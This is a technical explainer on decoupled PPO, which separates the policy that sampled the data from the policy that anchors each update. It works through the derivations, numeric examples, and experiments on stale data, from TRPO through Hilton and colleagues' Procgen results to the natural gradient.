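# Decoupled PPO: separating the policy that generated the data from the policy that anchors the update

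## The two jobs of PPO's old policy

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. It adjusts a neural network's weights so that actions that led to high scores become more probable. PPO limits how much the network changes in each round of adjustment by comparing it with an "old" copy of the network.

The old copy of the policy serves two purposes in PPO, but the same copy need not serve both. Decoupled PPO, a variant from 2021, uses a separate copy for each. In 2025, AReaL, a system for training language models, used the same idea so that a model could learn from text generated by its own earlier versions.

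### Policies, rollouts and the policy gradient

A policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in a state $s$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. Running the policy produces a rollout, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Training aims to raise $J(\theta)$, the average total reward of a rollout.

The obvious obstacle is that nobody can differentiate the environment. The policy gradient avoids the need to. The probability of a rollout is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum depend on $\theta$. The environment's terms vanish on differentiation. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through the derivation and arrives at

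$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in weight space that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better that action was than the policy's average at that point, so a positive advantage pushes the action's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. (The raw total reward in place of $A_t$ gives the same gradient on average, with more noise.)

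The subscript $\tau\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the formula holds for rollouts from the current policy. Once a gradient step changes $\theta$, the batch no longer comes from the current policy. Collecting a fresh batch for every step would be correct but would take a lot of compute.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the leftover data usable by reweighting it. To estimate an average under a distribution $p$ from samples of another distribution $q$, multiply each sample by $p/q$:

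$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big].$$

For example, a state might have two actions, left with a reward of 1 and right with a reward of 3. The policy that collected the data went left 80% of the time. The current policy goes left half the time, so its true average reward is 2. A hundred samples of the old data contain about 80 lefts and 20 rights. Their plain average reward is 1.4, which is too low for the current policy because the data contain too many lefts. The weights correct this by counting each left 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each right 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. The weighted total is 80 × 0.625 × 1 + 20 × 2.5 × 3 = 200, and dividing by the 100 samples gives 2.

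The correction gets noisier as the policies move apart. If the old policy had gone right only 1% of the time, each sample that went right would have a weight of 50. A batch of 100 samples with one right would still give an estimate of 2, but a batch with none, which happens more than a third of the time, would give about 0.5, and a batch with two would give about 3.5. The estimate is still correct on average, but it varies so much between batches that any single one is nearly useless.

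The weight for a whole rollout is the product of the ratios at every step, and such products grow fast. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), from the documentation of an open-source library for training language models, gives the example of a ratio of 1.1 at each step, which multiplies to about 2.6 over ten steps and about 13,780 over a hundred. PPO and its predecessor therefore weight each step only by its own ratio.

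### Why the update stays near the old policy

That predecessor is Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), from 2015. It maximises a "surrogate" for the true objective, the average over the batch of the probability ratio times the advantage. The ratio corrects for which action the old policy took in a given state, but the states are still the ones the old policy visited, as the formula in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2020) shows. A new policy that behaves very differently will reach other states, for which the batch has little or no data.

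TRPO's theory puts a bound on the damage. In the form that *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives,

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;L_{\pi_{\text{old}}}(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\,D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi_{\text{new}}),$$

where $L$ is the surrogate, $C$ a constant, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ that is zero when they are identical. True performance cannot fall below the surrogate minus a penalty for distance. A step that raises the right-hand side is therefore safe, and near the old policy the penalty is small. TRPO turns this into a rule: maximise the surrogate while the average KL divergence from the old policy stays under a limit $\delta$. The region inside the limit is the trust region.

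### PPO's two objectives

TRPO works but is awkward to implement. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted the same stability from ordinary gradient steps. They gave two objectives, both built on the ratio $r_t(\theta)=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$. One subtracts a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, measured at each state in the batch:

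$$L^{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[r_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi_\theta)\big].$$

The other, which became the standard, clips the ratio:

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big].$$

The hats mark averages and estimates from a finite batch, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2.

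Suppose the old policy gave some action a probability of 0.10. If the advantage is positive, the objective rises as the current policy makes the action more likely, up to 0.12. Above that it is flat, so the sample contributes no gradient. If the advantage is negative, the objective rises as the action becomes less likely, down to 0.08, and is flat below that. The minimum in the formula keeps the gradient when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. For example, if updates on other samples have lowered the probability of an action with positive advantage to 0.07, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the sample still pushes the probability back up.

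Even with clipping, an action's probability can move well past 0.12, because all samples share the same weights and gradients from the rest of the batch still change them. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region, whereas the KL-penalised objective defines one implicitly. Clipping nevertheless did better in the 2017 experiments. Schulman and colleagues ran each version on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best penalty, with a coefficient that doubled or halved to keep the KL divergence near a target, averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, in large part because training on one task, a running "half cheetah", ended far below the random policy's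 score.

### One loop, one old policy

PPO alternates between collecting data and learning from it. Parallel actors run $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for a fixed number of steps, and the trainer estimates an advantage for every step. It then makes several passes over the batch, taking a gradient step on each minibatch. Finally it copies the new weights into $\pi_{\text{old}}$, discards the batch and starts again.

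*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021), which introduced decoupled PPO, gives typical numbers. Its default PPO runs 256 copies of a game for 256 steps each, which makes 65,536 steps of data. It then makes three passes over the data, with eight minibatches per pass, so the old policy stays fixed for 24 gradient steps. At the first step every ratio equals 1, so clipping has no effect and the update is a plain policy-gradient step. By the last step the current policy has moved and some ratios have reached the clipping limits.

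Throughout the loop, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ does two jobs. It is the behaviour policy, which sampled the data, so it belongs in the denominator of the importance weight. It is also the proximal policy, or anchor, from which PPO measures how far the update has gone. The two jobs appear separately in the KL-penalised objective, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ occurs once in the ratio and once in the penalty, whereas the clipped objective uses a single ratio for both.

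The ratio's denominator must be the policy that sampled the data, because any other policy there biases the gradient, but which policy to centre the limit on is a design choice. This choice doesn't arise in the loop above, because the policy that collected the batch is also the most recent one before the update. In this sense, standard PPO is a coupled objective.

Hilton and colleagues reject the usual argument for using the same policy in both jobs. As they summarise it, the limit must be centred on the data-collecting policy because an update that goes far from that policy cannot be trusted. This argument, which comes from TRPO, made the coupling look necessary as well as convenient. Their objection carries some weight because Schulman, one of Hilton's co-authors, was also first author of both the TRPO and PPO papers, but it needed an experiment to support it.

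### Language models, and a third policy that does neither job

This scheme applies to language models with little change. An action is one token (a word or piece of a word), the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and a rollout is a complete response. The environment only appends each token to the text. The ratio $r_t$ compares the probabilities that two versions of the model assign to the same token in the same context. According to Lambert, it is usually computed by subtracting one log-probability from the other and exponentiating the result. He says it is common to take one to four gradient steps per batch before the old policy changes.

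Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a reference policy, which is easy to confuse with the anchor. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began, and a KL penalty against it keeps the model from drifting too far over the whole of training. Unlike the anchor, which changes every few gradient steps, the reference policy stays fixed, and it does not sample the data or centre the clipping range. Many training runs for reasoning models drop the KL penalty but keep the clipping.

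### What was known about lag by 2020

This loop wastes compute because the actors and the trainer each sit idle while the other works. Large systems avoid this by running both continuously. The data then come from a policy that is some number of updates out of date, so the coupled objective can no longer assume that the policy that generated the data is also the latest policy when the update begins.

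*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in a large training system. The system, OpenAI Five, used PPO to learn a team video game and beat the world champions in April 2019. A training game could take up to two hours, so waiting for complete games played with the latest weights would have allowed only one update every two hours. In an early design, the machines playing the games sent their data only after a game finished, when the data could be thousands of gradient steps old. The resulting gradients were "often useless or destructive".

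The team defined staleness as the version number being trained minus the version number that generated the sample, with a new version every 32 gradient steps. In smaller runs covering about the first week of training, adding about eight versions of staleness slowed learning significantly. Eight versions is 256 gradient steps, which took only a few minutes in a project that lasted ten months. The team engineered the final system to send data after about every 30 seconds of play, aiming for a staleness between 0 and 1. They also suggested looking for optimisation methods that tolerate older data better.

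These runs show that stale data hurt PPO, but not why. Under the standard objective, older data make the importance correction noisier and the anchor older, so varying staleness doesn't separate the two effects.

DeepMind had tried a different approach a year earlier in *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018). Many actors send their rollouts to a central learner, whose policy may be several updates ahead by the time it uses them. The learner multiplies each policy-gradient step by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the behaviour policy's, capped so that no single sample dominates. A related correction, V-trace, adjusts the value estimates used to compute the advantages. The cap makes the value estimates less accurate, because they converge to those of a policy somewhere between the current one and the behaviour policy. IMPALA processed 250,000 game frames per second,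 over 30 times the rate of single-machine A3C, an earlier method.

IMPALA thus corrected for which policy generated the data but had no anchor for the update. According to Luo, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *IMPACT*, this meant it could not safely take several gradient steps on one batch, as PPO can. They added a third network, the target, which copied the learner's weights at intervals and gave the update a stable anchor. On control tasks with asynchronous data, they compared possible denominators for PPO's clipped ratio. Dividing by the probability under the worker that sampled the data gave stable training but poor performance, which they attributed to workers with different weights pushing the learner's updates in different directions. Dividing by the target's probability led to sudden collapses midway through training. Their own version divides by whichever is larger, the target's probability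 or a fraction of the worker's.

This almost separates the two jobs. But when the target's probability is larger than the worker's, the worker's drops out of the ratio, which then no longer corrects for the worker having chosen the action. V-trace still corrects the advantages. The experiments also suggest that the anchor's age matters little across a wide range of update intervals, although the agent failed to learn when the target copied the learner every one to four iterations and learned more slowly when the target changed too rarely.

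## Splitting the old policy in two: the objectives of 2021

Stale data make PPO's formulas ambiguous. If a batch comes from a policy that is several updates old, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ could mean that policy or the latest policy before the update begins. Hilton and colleagues regard both readings as natural and note that the original objectives don't specify which to use. IMPACT had put the larger of two probabilities into a single denominator. Hilton and colleagues instead gave separate places in the objective to the behaviour policy $\pi_{\text{behav}}$, which sampled the data, and the proximal policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, which anchors the update.

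The example throughout is one token that an older version of a language model sampled with probability 0.10. By the time the sample reaches the trainer, the model has changed and gives the same token, in the same context, a probability of 0.20. So $\pi_{\text{behav}}=0.10$ and $\pi_{\text{prox}}=0.20$. The current policy $\pi_\theta$ starts at 0.20 and moves as the trainer takes gradient steps. The clipping range is $\epsilon=0.2$ and the advantage is +1, so the token was a good choice and should become more likely.

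### The penalised objective

In the KL-penalised objective, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ already appears once in the ratio and once in the penalty, the split is a simple substitution. Hilton and colleagues keep the behaviour policy in the ratio and put the proximal policy in the penalty:

$$L^{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{decoupled}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{behav}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\hat A_t-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{prox}}(\cdot\mid s_t),\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

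The ratio concerns only the action that the behaviour policy sampled, while the penalty compares the whole action distributions of the current policy and $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ at a state. The trainer can compute the penalty by running both networks on that state. $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ doesn't need to have generated the data, so any recent copy of the network can serve as $\pi_{\text{prox}}$.

The choice of anchor matters from the first gradient step. Suppose for simplicity that the token has a single alternative. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the token's log-odds is then $\pi_\theta$ minus the anchor's probability. With the behaviour policy as anchor, this gradient starts at 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, so the penalty immediately pulls the token's probability back towards 0.10, whether or not the token was good. With the recent policy as anchor, the penalty's gradient starts at zero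 and grows to $0.02\beta$ by the time $\pi_\theta$ reaches 0.22.

### The second use hidden in the clipped objective

The clipped objective is less obvious, because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ appears in it only once, inside the ratio $r_t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. One sample contributes

$$\min\big(r_tA,\;\mathrm{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A\big).$$

Replacing $\pi_{\text{old}}$ here with either policy would change the importance correction and the clipping limits together. To separate them, Hilton and colleagues rewrite the expression. Clipping and taking a minimum both allow a positive constant to move outside: for $c>0$, $\mathrm{clip}(cx,ca,cb)=c\,\mathrm{clip}(x,a,b)$ and $\min(cx,cy)=c\min(x,y)$. With $c=1/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the sample's contribution becomes

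$$\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\min\Big(\pi_\theta A,\;\mathrm{clip}\big(\pi_\theta,(1-\epsilon)\pi_{\text{old}},(1+\epsilon)\pi_{\text{old}}\big)A\Big).$$

This has the same value as before, but now $\pi_{\text{old}}$ appears three times. The factor in front divides by the probability with which the sampler chose the action, so it belongs to the importance correction and has to be $\pi_{\text{behav}}$. The other two set the limits on the current policy's probability, and $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ can go there:

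$$\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\min\Big(\pi_\theta A,\;\mathrm{clip}\big(\pi_\theta,(1-\epsilon)\pi_{\text{prox}},(1+\epsilon)\pi_{\text{prox}}\big)A\Big).$$

For the example token this is $10\times\min(\pi_\theta,\mathrm{clip}(\pi_\theta,0.16,0.24))$. The 10 comes from the old sampler and the limits come from the recent policy.

Taking $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ out of the minimum by the same rule gives the objective in its usual form:

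$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}_{\text{decoupled}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[w_t\,\min\big(r_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{behav}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad r_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The behaviour weight $w_t$ corrects for which policy generated the data. The proximal ratio $r_t$, which now has the anchor in its denominator, measures how far the update has moved the policy. Li's account of the method for language models describes them as corrections for two separate drifts. The drift from the sampling policy to the anchor happened before the update began, and the drift from the anchor to the current policy happens during it.

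The trainer needs each token's probability under the policy that generated the data, the anchor policy, and the current policy. The sampler can store the first when it generates the text, and the trainer already computes the third at every gradient step, so only the anchor's probability requires extra computation. Because the anchor doesn't change while the trainer differentiates the objective, $w_t$ is a constant that scales the sample's gradient.

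### What the anchor changes

The two factors have a simple product:

$$w_t\,r_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}.$$

Where clipping is inactive, the minimum equals $r_tA$, so the sample contributes $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{behav}})A$ and the anchor cancels. Where clipping is active, the sample contributes $w_t(1+\epsilon)A$ if the advantage is positive and $w_t(1-\epsilon)A$ if it is negative. Neither expression depends on $\theta$, so the gradient is zero. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient from one sample is

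$$g_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and } \pi_\theta>(1+\epsilon)\pi_{\text{prox}},\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and } \pi_\theta<(1-\epsilon)\pi_{\text{prox}},\\[2pt] \dfrac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the clipped objective, the anchor only determines which samples have zero gradient. It doesn't affect the size or direction of the other samples' gradients, so two anchors that leave every sample in a minibatch unclipped produce exactly the same update. This isn't true of the KL-penalised objective, because its penalty adds a gradient at almost any state where the current policy differs from the anchor.

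The objective has no derivative exactly at the edge of the clipping range. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) proves the corresponding result for standard PPO, that the clipped and unclipped gradients are equal as long as the ratios stay inside the range. It also notes that limiting the effect of clipping to ratios outside the range does not by itself make repeated updates on one batch unbiased. Decoupling doesn't remove this bias either, because the states in the batch still come from the behaviour policy.

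Hilton and colleagues offer a sanity check. If $\epsilon$ is infinite, clipping never happens, and if $\beta$ is zero, the penalty vanishes. In either case, the objective no longer depends on the anchor and becomes the ordinary importance-sampled policy-gradient objective. We can also check that if $\pi_{\text{prox}}=\pi_{\text{behav}}$, every behaviour weight is 1 and the formula reduces to standard PPO.

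Using the current policy as the anchor has the same effect as an infinite $\epsilon$. *Where It Breaks* (2026), which examines a vision-language model playing Pac-Man, describes an implementation that does this. It takes the anchor's log-probability from the current policy and blocks the gradient through that copy. The proximal ratio therefore always equals 1, and the clipping parameter of 0.05 has no effect. The implementation also caps the behaviour weight at 2, which breaks the identity when the cap applies. If the older model had given the example token a probability of 0.05, its weight would be 4, the cap would reduce it to 2, and the product of the ratio and the weight would no longer equal $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{behav}}$.

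### One token under three objectives

A trainer could apply PPO centred on the behaviour policy, PPO with the recent policy in both roles, or the decoupled objective to the example token. The table gives the token's contribution to each objective as its probability under the current policy rises from 0.20 to 0.22 and then 0.25. The number in brackets is the factor that multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ in the gradient.

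| Current probability $\pi_\theta$ | Behaviour policy in both jobs | Recent policy in both jobs | Decoupled | True importance ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{behav}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.2 (0) | 1.0 (1.0) | 2.0 (2.0) | 2.0 |
| 0.22 | 1.2 (0) | 1.1 (1.1) | 2.2 (2.2) | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 (0) | 1.2 (0) | 2.4 (0) | 2.5 |

PPO centred on the behaviour policy would stop rewarding increases in the token's probability above 0.12. The token is already at 0.20 because of earlier updates, so clipping removes its gradient before the trainer takes a step, even though the token has a positive advantage. Widening the clipping range would help little. To keep the gradient at 0.20, $\epsilon$ would have to exceed 1, and the lower limit, $1-\epsilon$, would then be negative and never apply.

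Using the recent policy for both jobs sets the limit at a sensible 0.24 but gives each sample half the weight it should have. The recent policy would choose the token twice as often as the old one did, so each sample should count twice instead of once.

The decoupled objective gives the correct weights of 2.0 and 2.2 at the first two points, and it stops increasing once the current policy's probability reaches 0.24. At 0.25, that probability is 25% above the anchor's, so the gradient is zero and the contribution stays at 2 × 1.2 = 2.4.

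The wrong weights matter because more data won't average them away. Suppose again that the token has one alternative, with probability 0.90 under the old model and 0.80 under the recent one. For the advantages to average zero under the recent policy, the alternative must have an advantage of −0.25. Raising the token's log-odds changes its log-probability at a rate of 0.80 and that of the alternative at a rate of −0.20. At the start of the update, the true policy gradient in this context is therefore

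$$0.20\times1\times0.80+0.80\times(-0.25)\times(-0.20)=0.20.$$

The decoupled objective also gives 0.20 on average. Using the recent policy for both jobs gives 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125, regardless of batch size. Using the behaviour policy for both gives 0.04, all of it from the alternative. All three updates are in the right direction here, but with more than two actions the errors differ from action to action, so the direction can also be wrong.

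### When the advantage is negative

Now suppose the same token turned out badly, with an advantage of −1. At probabilities of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.25, the decoupled objective gives −2.0, −2.2 and −2.5. None is clipped, even at 0.25, because raising the probability of a bad token moves the policy in the wrong direction. Clipping starts only when the probability falls below 0.16, and the contribution then stays at 2 × (−0.8) = −1.6. The objective limits what the policy can gain from a large ratio but not the penalty, an asymmetry that *KLip-PPO* (2026) calls a "one-sided trust region".

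PPO centred on the behaviour policy gives the same values at these three points, −2.0, −2.2 and −2.5, so its weights are correct this time. But its lower limit is 0.08, so the sample keeps pushing the token's probability down until it is 60% below its value under the recent policy, whereas the decoupled objective would stop at 20% below. Using the recent policy for both the weights and the limit again gives the correct limit, 0.16, but weights half as large as they should be.

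Centring the clipping range on an old policy causes a problem when a token's probability has since changed a lot. The example token has become much more likely since the old model sampled it, so only a negative advantage can now move it. If it had become much less likely, only a positive advantage could move it. In both cases, the only samples that still have an effect are those that push the policy back towards where it used to be. The stale KL penalty has a similar effect, as it pulled the token back towards 0.10.

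The correct weights for negative advantages also explain why Li warns against multiplying by a separate importance weight when the clipping range is centred on the behaviour policy. The clipped ratio already contains the importance correction, so the extra weight would count it twice. At 0.20, the bad token would contribute −4 instead of −2.

Decoupling gives up some protection. When the clipping range is centred on the behaviour policy, an action with positive advantage contributes at most 1.2 times that advantage, but with a separate anchor it can contribute far more because the behaviour weight has no upper limit. In their experiments with stale data, Hilton and colleagues adjusted the behaviour policy's probabilities to keep $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{behav}}$ below 100 for numerical stability.

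### Precursors in mirror descent

The idea that the anchor need not be the sampler was not entirely new in 2021. Hilton and colleagues trace it to work on mirror descent, a general method of optimisation. Each step of mirror descent improves an objective while paying a penalty for distance from the previous solution. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, applied this to reinforcement learning with the update

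$$\mu_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\mu}\Big\{\rho(\mu)-\frac{1}{\eta}D(\mu\,\|\,\mu_k)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mu$ records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there in the long run, $\rho(\mu)$ is the resulting average reward, $D$ is a divergence similar to KL, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. They showed that TRPO, in the form with a penalty, is an approximate version of this update. The approximation is that TRPO ignores how a new policy changes which states it visits. Its update then has an exact solution,

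$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta A(s,a)}.$$

For the example token, with $\eta=0.2$ and the same two advantages of +1 and −0.25, this moves the probability from 0.20 to about 0.243. The calculation does not use the old model's 0.10. Neu and colleagues derive their algorithms on the assumption that the rewards and transitions are fully known, so there are no samples to correct for and no behaviour policy, but the updates still have an anchor. This seems to me the clearest theoretical sign that the two jobs are separate.

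Their paper appeared two months before PPO, so it discusses only TRPO, but PPO's KL-penalised objective has nearly the same form. The anchor does have to move, though. Neu and colleagues compared methods in a small grid world over a range of values of $\eta$, with 20 runs for each. One method, which kept both $\eta$ and its reference policy fixed, never found the route to the largest reward. The methods that penalised distance from the previous policy sometimes found it at intermediate values of $\eta$.

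Tomar, Shani and colleagues came closer to the decoupled objective in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020). They point out that the gradient of the KL penalty is zero at the anchor, so an algorithm that takes one gradient step and then moves the anchor is the plain policy gradient. In their experiments with fresh data, ten steps per anchor worked better than one.

They also built a version for old data. It draws states from a buffer of up to a million past steps, collected by many earlier policies, and pulls the current policy towards a separate, recent copy of itself. Taking many gradient steps after every step in the environment would have been too slow, so they took one and refreshed the copy only every 1,000 steps, though no single interval was best on every task. On six simulated robotics tasks, with five runs each, this version performed about as well as soft actor-critic, a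 popular algorithm whose loss has no such anchor. Combining old data with a recent anchor therefore worked, but the comparison gives little evidence that the anchor improved the results.

Hilton and colleagues describe this as a similar decoupled objective from concurrent work, but it lacks one of their two parts, the behaviour weight. Tomar and colleagues train a second network to estimate the value of any action in any state. Their policy update samples a new action from the current policy and uses that network to estimate its value, so it doesn't matter how likely the old policy was to choose the action in the buffer. PPO has an advantage estimate only for the action that the behaviour policy took, and it needs the behaviour weight to use that estimate correctly.

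## The stale-data experiment and what it said about trust regions

The Dota 2 runs showed that stale data slow PPO down, but in those runs the anchor was as old as the data. Hilton and colleagues used the decoupled objective to combine old data with a recent anchor, so they could find out how much of the slowdown came from the old data and how much from the old anchor.

The experiment used Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games. Each agent was an IMPALA-style convolutional network, trained by default for 100 million steps of play. To make the data artificially stale, the trainer held each batch in a buffer for a fixed number of iterations before using it. By default, each iteration had 65,536 steps of play and 24 gradient steps, so with a staleness of eight iterations, the policy that had collected a batch was 192 gradient steps behind the policy about to learn from it.

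Hilton and colleagues compared three methods: PPO using the recent policy in both jobs, PPO using the behaviour policy in both jobs, and the decoupled objective. They ran four random seeds and averaged the results over all 16 games.

### What happened under each objective

When the recent policy was used both as the data-generating policy and as the anchor, training was highly unstable even with slightly stale data. Hilton and colleagues attribute this to bias, because the update treats the batch as if the recent policy had collected it. Suppose the old policy made a certain bad move 30% of the time and the recent policy makes it 1% of the time. The move still fills 30% of the batch. Each occurrence should get a weight of 1/30 but gets full weight, so the update pushes against the move 30 times too hard. Earlier updates have already corrected this mistake, and training on each old batch in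 the buffer corrects it again. This delayed overcorrection could explain the instability, although the experiment didn't test for it directly.

Luo and colleagues suggested a related cause for the sudden collapses they saw when they divided by the target network's probability alone. When the learner changes quickly, an action that a worker sampled can become very unlikely under the newer network, and dividing by a small probability gives a large ratio. In the example, if other updates raise the bad move's probability from 1% to 5%, the ratio is 5, whereas the correct weight is 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. Clipping doesn't help because it doesn't limit the ratio when a bad action becomes more likely.

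When PPO uses the behaviour policy both to compute the importance weights and to anchor the update, the weights are correct but learning is too slow. With fresh data, clipping at 0.2 lets a good action's probability rise by 20% in one iteration before the incentive to raise it further disappears. With data one iteration old, that 20% is spread over two iterations, or about 9.5% each, and with data eight iterations old, it is spread over nine, or about 2% each. Real updates can exceed these limits, but older data still restrict the policy's rate of change more tightly. Hilton and colleagues found that this tighter limit slowed learning unnecessarily when the data were only slightly stale.

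The decoupled objective did much better. Performance hardly fell until the data were about eight iterations old, which is more than 500,000 steps of play. The other two objectives used equally old data, so at moderate staleness most of the drop in their performance came from incorrect weights or an old anchor, not from the data's age. Capping the importance ratio at 100 made the correction slightly inexact, but only for actions that had become at least a hundred times more likely since the old policy sampled them.

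In one result that favours the coupled objective, Hilton and colleagues found that anchoring on the behaviour policy gave helpful extra stability when the data were very stale. This is likely because the anchor slows the policy's changes more as the data age. The policy then stays close to the policies that collected the data, so the importance weights stay near 1 and the states in the batch remain typical of those the current policy visits. Under the decoupled objective, the policy doesn't slow down, so the gap between it and the data grows with the lag. The behaviour weight corrects for the old policy's choice of actions, with increasing noise, but it doesn't correct for the states.

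### Speed and distance

Hilton and colleagues take these results as evidence against the usual argument for a trust region. They conclude that the policy's distance from the one that collected the data is irrelevant, and that the speed at which the policy changes matters instead. In their view, the anchor's age matters because it affects that speed, and it makes no difference whether the anchor collected the data. Their own result for very stale data suggests that this conclusion is too strong.

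Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse*, give a theoretical result that connects speed and distance. They extend TRPO's performance guarantee to data from several earlier policies. Their penalty uses total variation (TV), a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The penalty depends on the distance from the new policy to the policies that collected the data, as the traditional argument requires. But that distance can't exceed the sum of the steps in between. If $\pi_k$ is the recent policy and a batch comes from the policy $i$ updates earlier, then

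$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{k-i})\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(\pi_\theta,\pi_k)+\sum_{j=1}^{i}\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{k-j+1},\pi_{k-j}),$$

averaged over the states in the batch. The current update can change only the first term on the right. Limiting every update relative to the latest policy therefore also limits the distance from the data, provided the data aren't too old.

Queeney and colleagues also show that clipping keeps the average total variation of one update to roughly $\epsilon/2$, which is 0.1 when $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The total variation between the current policy and the one that generated the data is therefore at most about 0.2 for data one iteration old, but could reach 0.9 for data eight iterations old, close to the maximum of 1. This is a worst case, since successive updates can be smaller or partly cancel out, but it is consistent with the experiment's results for both short and long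 lags. Limiting the size of each update is enough to keep the policy near the data only when the lag is short.

GePPO, the algorithm that Queeney and colleagues built on this bound, also centres its clipping range on the most recent policy, but the width of the range differs slightly. GePPO lets the ratio to the behaviour policy move by $\epsilon$ in either direction from its starting value, while decoupled PPO lets it move by a fraction $\epsilon$ of that value. In the earlier example, the token's probability rose from 0.10 to 0.20, so the ratio starts at 2. GePPO would clip it at 1.8 and 2.2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.18 and 0.22, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for decoupled PPO. For a token that has become less likely, GePPO's range is the wider of the two. Queeney and colleagues report better performance than PPO on simulated robotics tasks, but GePPO also reuses data and adapts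 its learning rate, so this is only indirect evidence for centring the range on the most recent policy.

### PPO as a natural policy gradient method

If PPO works by limiting speed, the usual description of it as an approximate trust-region method is misleading. Hilton and colleagues speculate that it is better viewed as a natural policy gradient method, a type of algorithm Kakade introduced in *A Natural Policy Gradient* (2002).

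Ordinary gradient ascent follows the direction that improves reward most for a given change in the network's weights. But the same change in the weights can alter the policy a lot or hardly at all. Suppose a single weight $\theta$ sets the probability of an action through the logistic function, $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Raising $\theta$ from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising $\theta$ from 5 to 6 raises it only from 0.993 to 0.998.

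The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change. It multiplies the ordinary gradient $g$ by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix $F$, which records how sensitive those probabilities are to the weights:

$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\,(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta)^{\top}\big],\qquad \text{natural gradient}=F^{-1}g.$$

In the one-weight example, suppose the action earns $\Delta$ more than its only alternative. The ordinary gradient is $p(1-p)\Delta$. If the better action has a probability of 0.01, this is about $0.01\Delta$, so learning is very slow where the policy has most to gain. The natural gradient divides the ordinary gradient by the Fisher information, which is $p(1-p)$, so it equals $\Delta$ whatever the probability.

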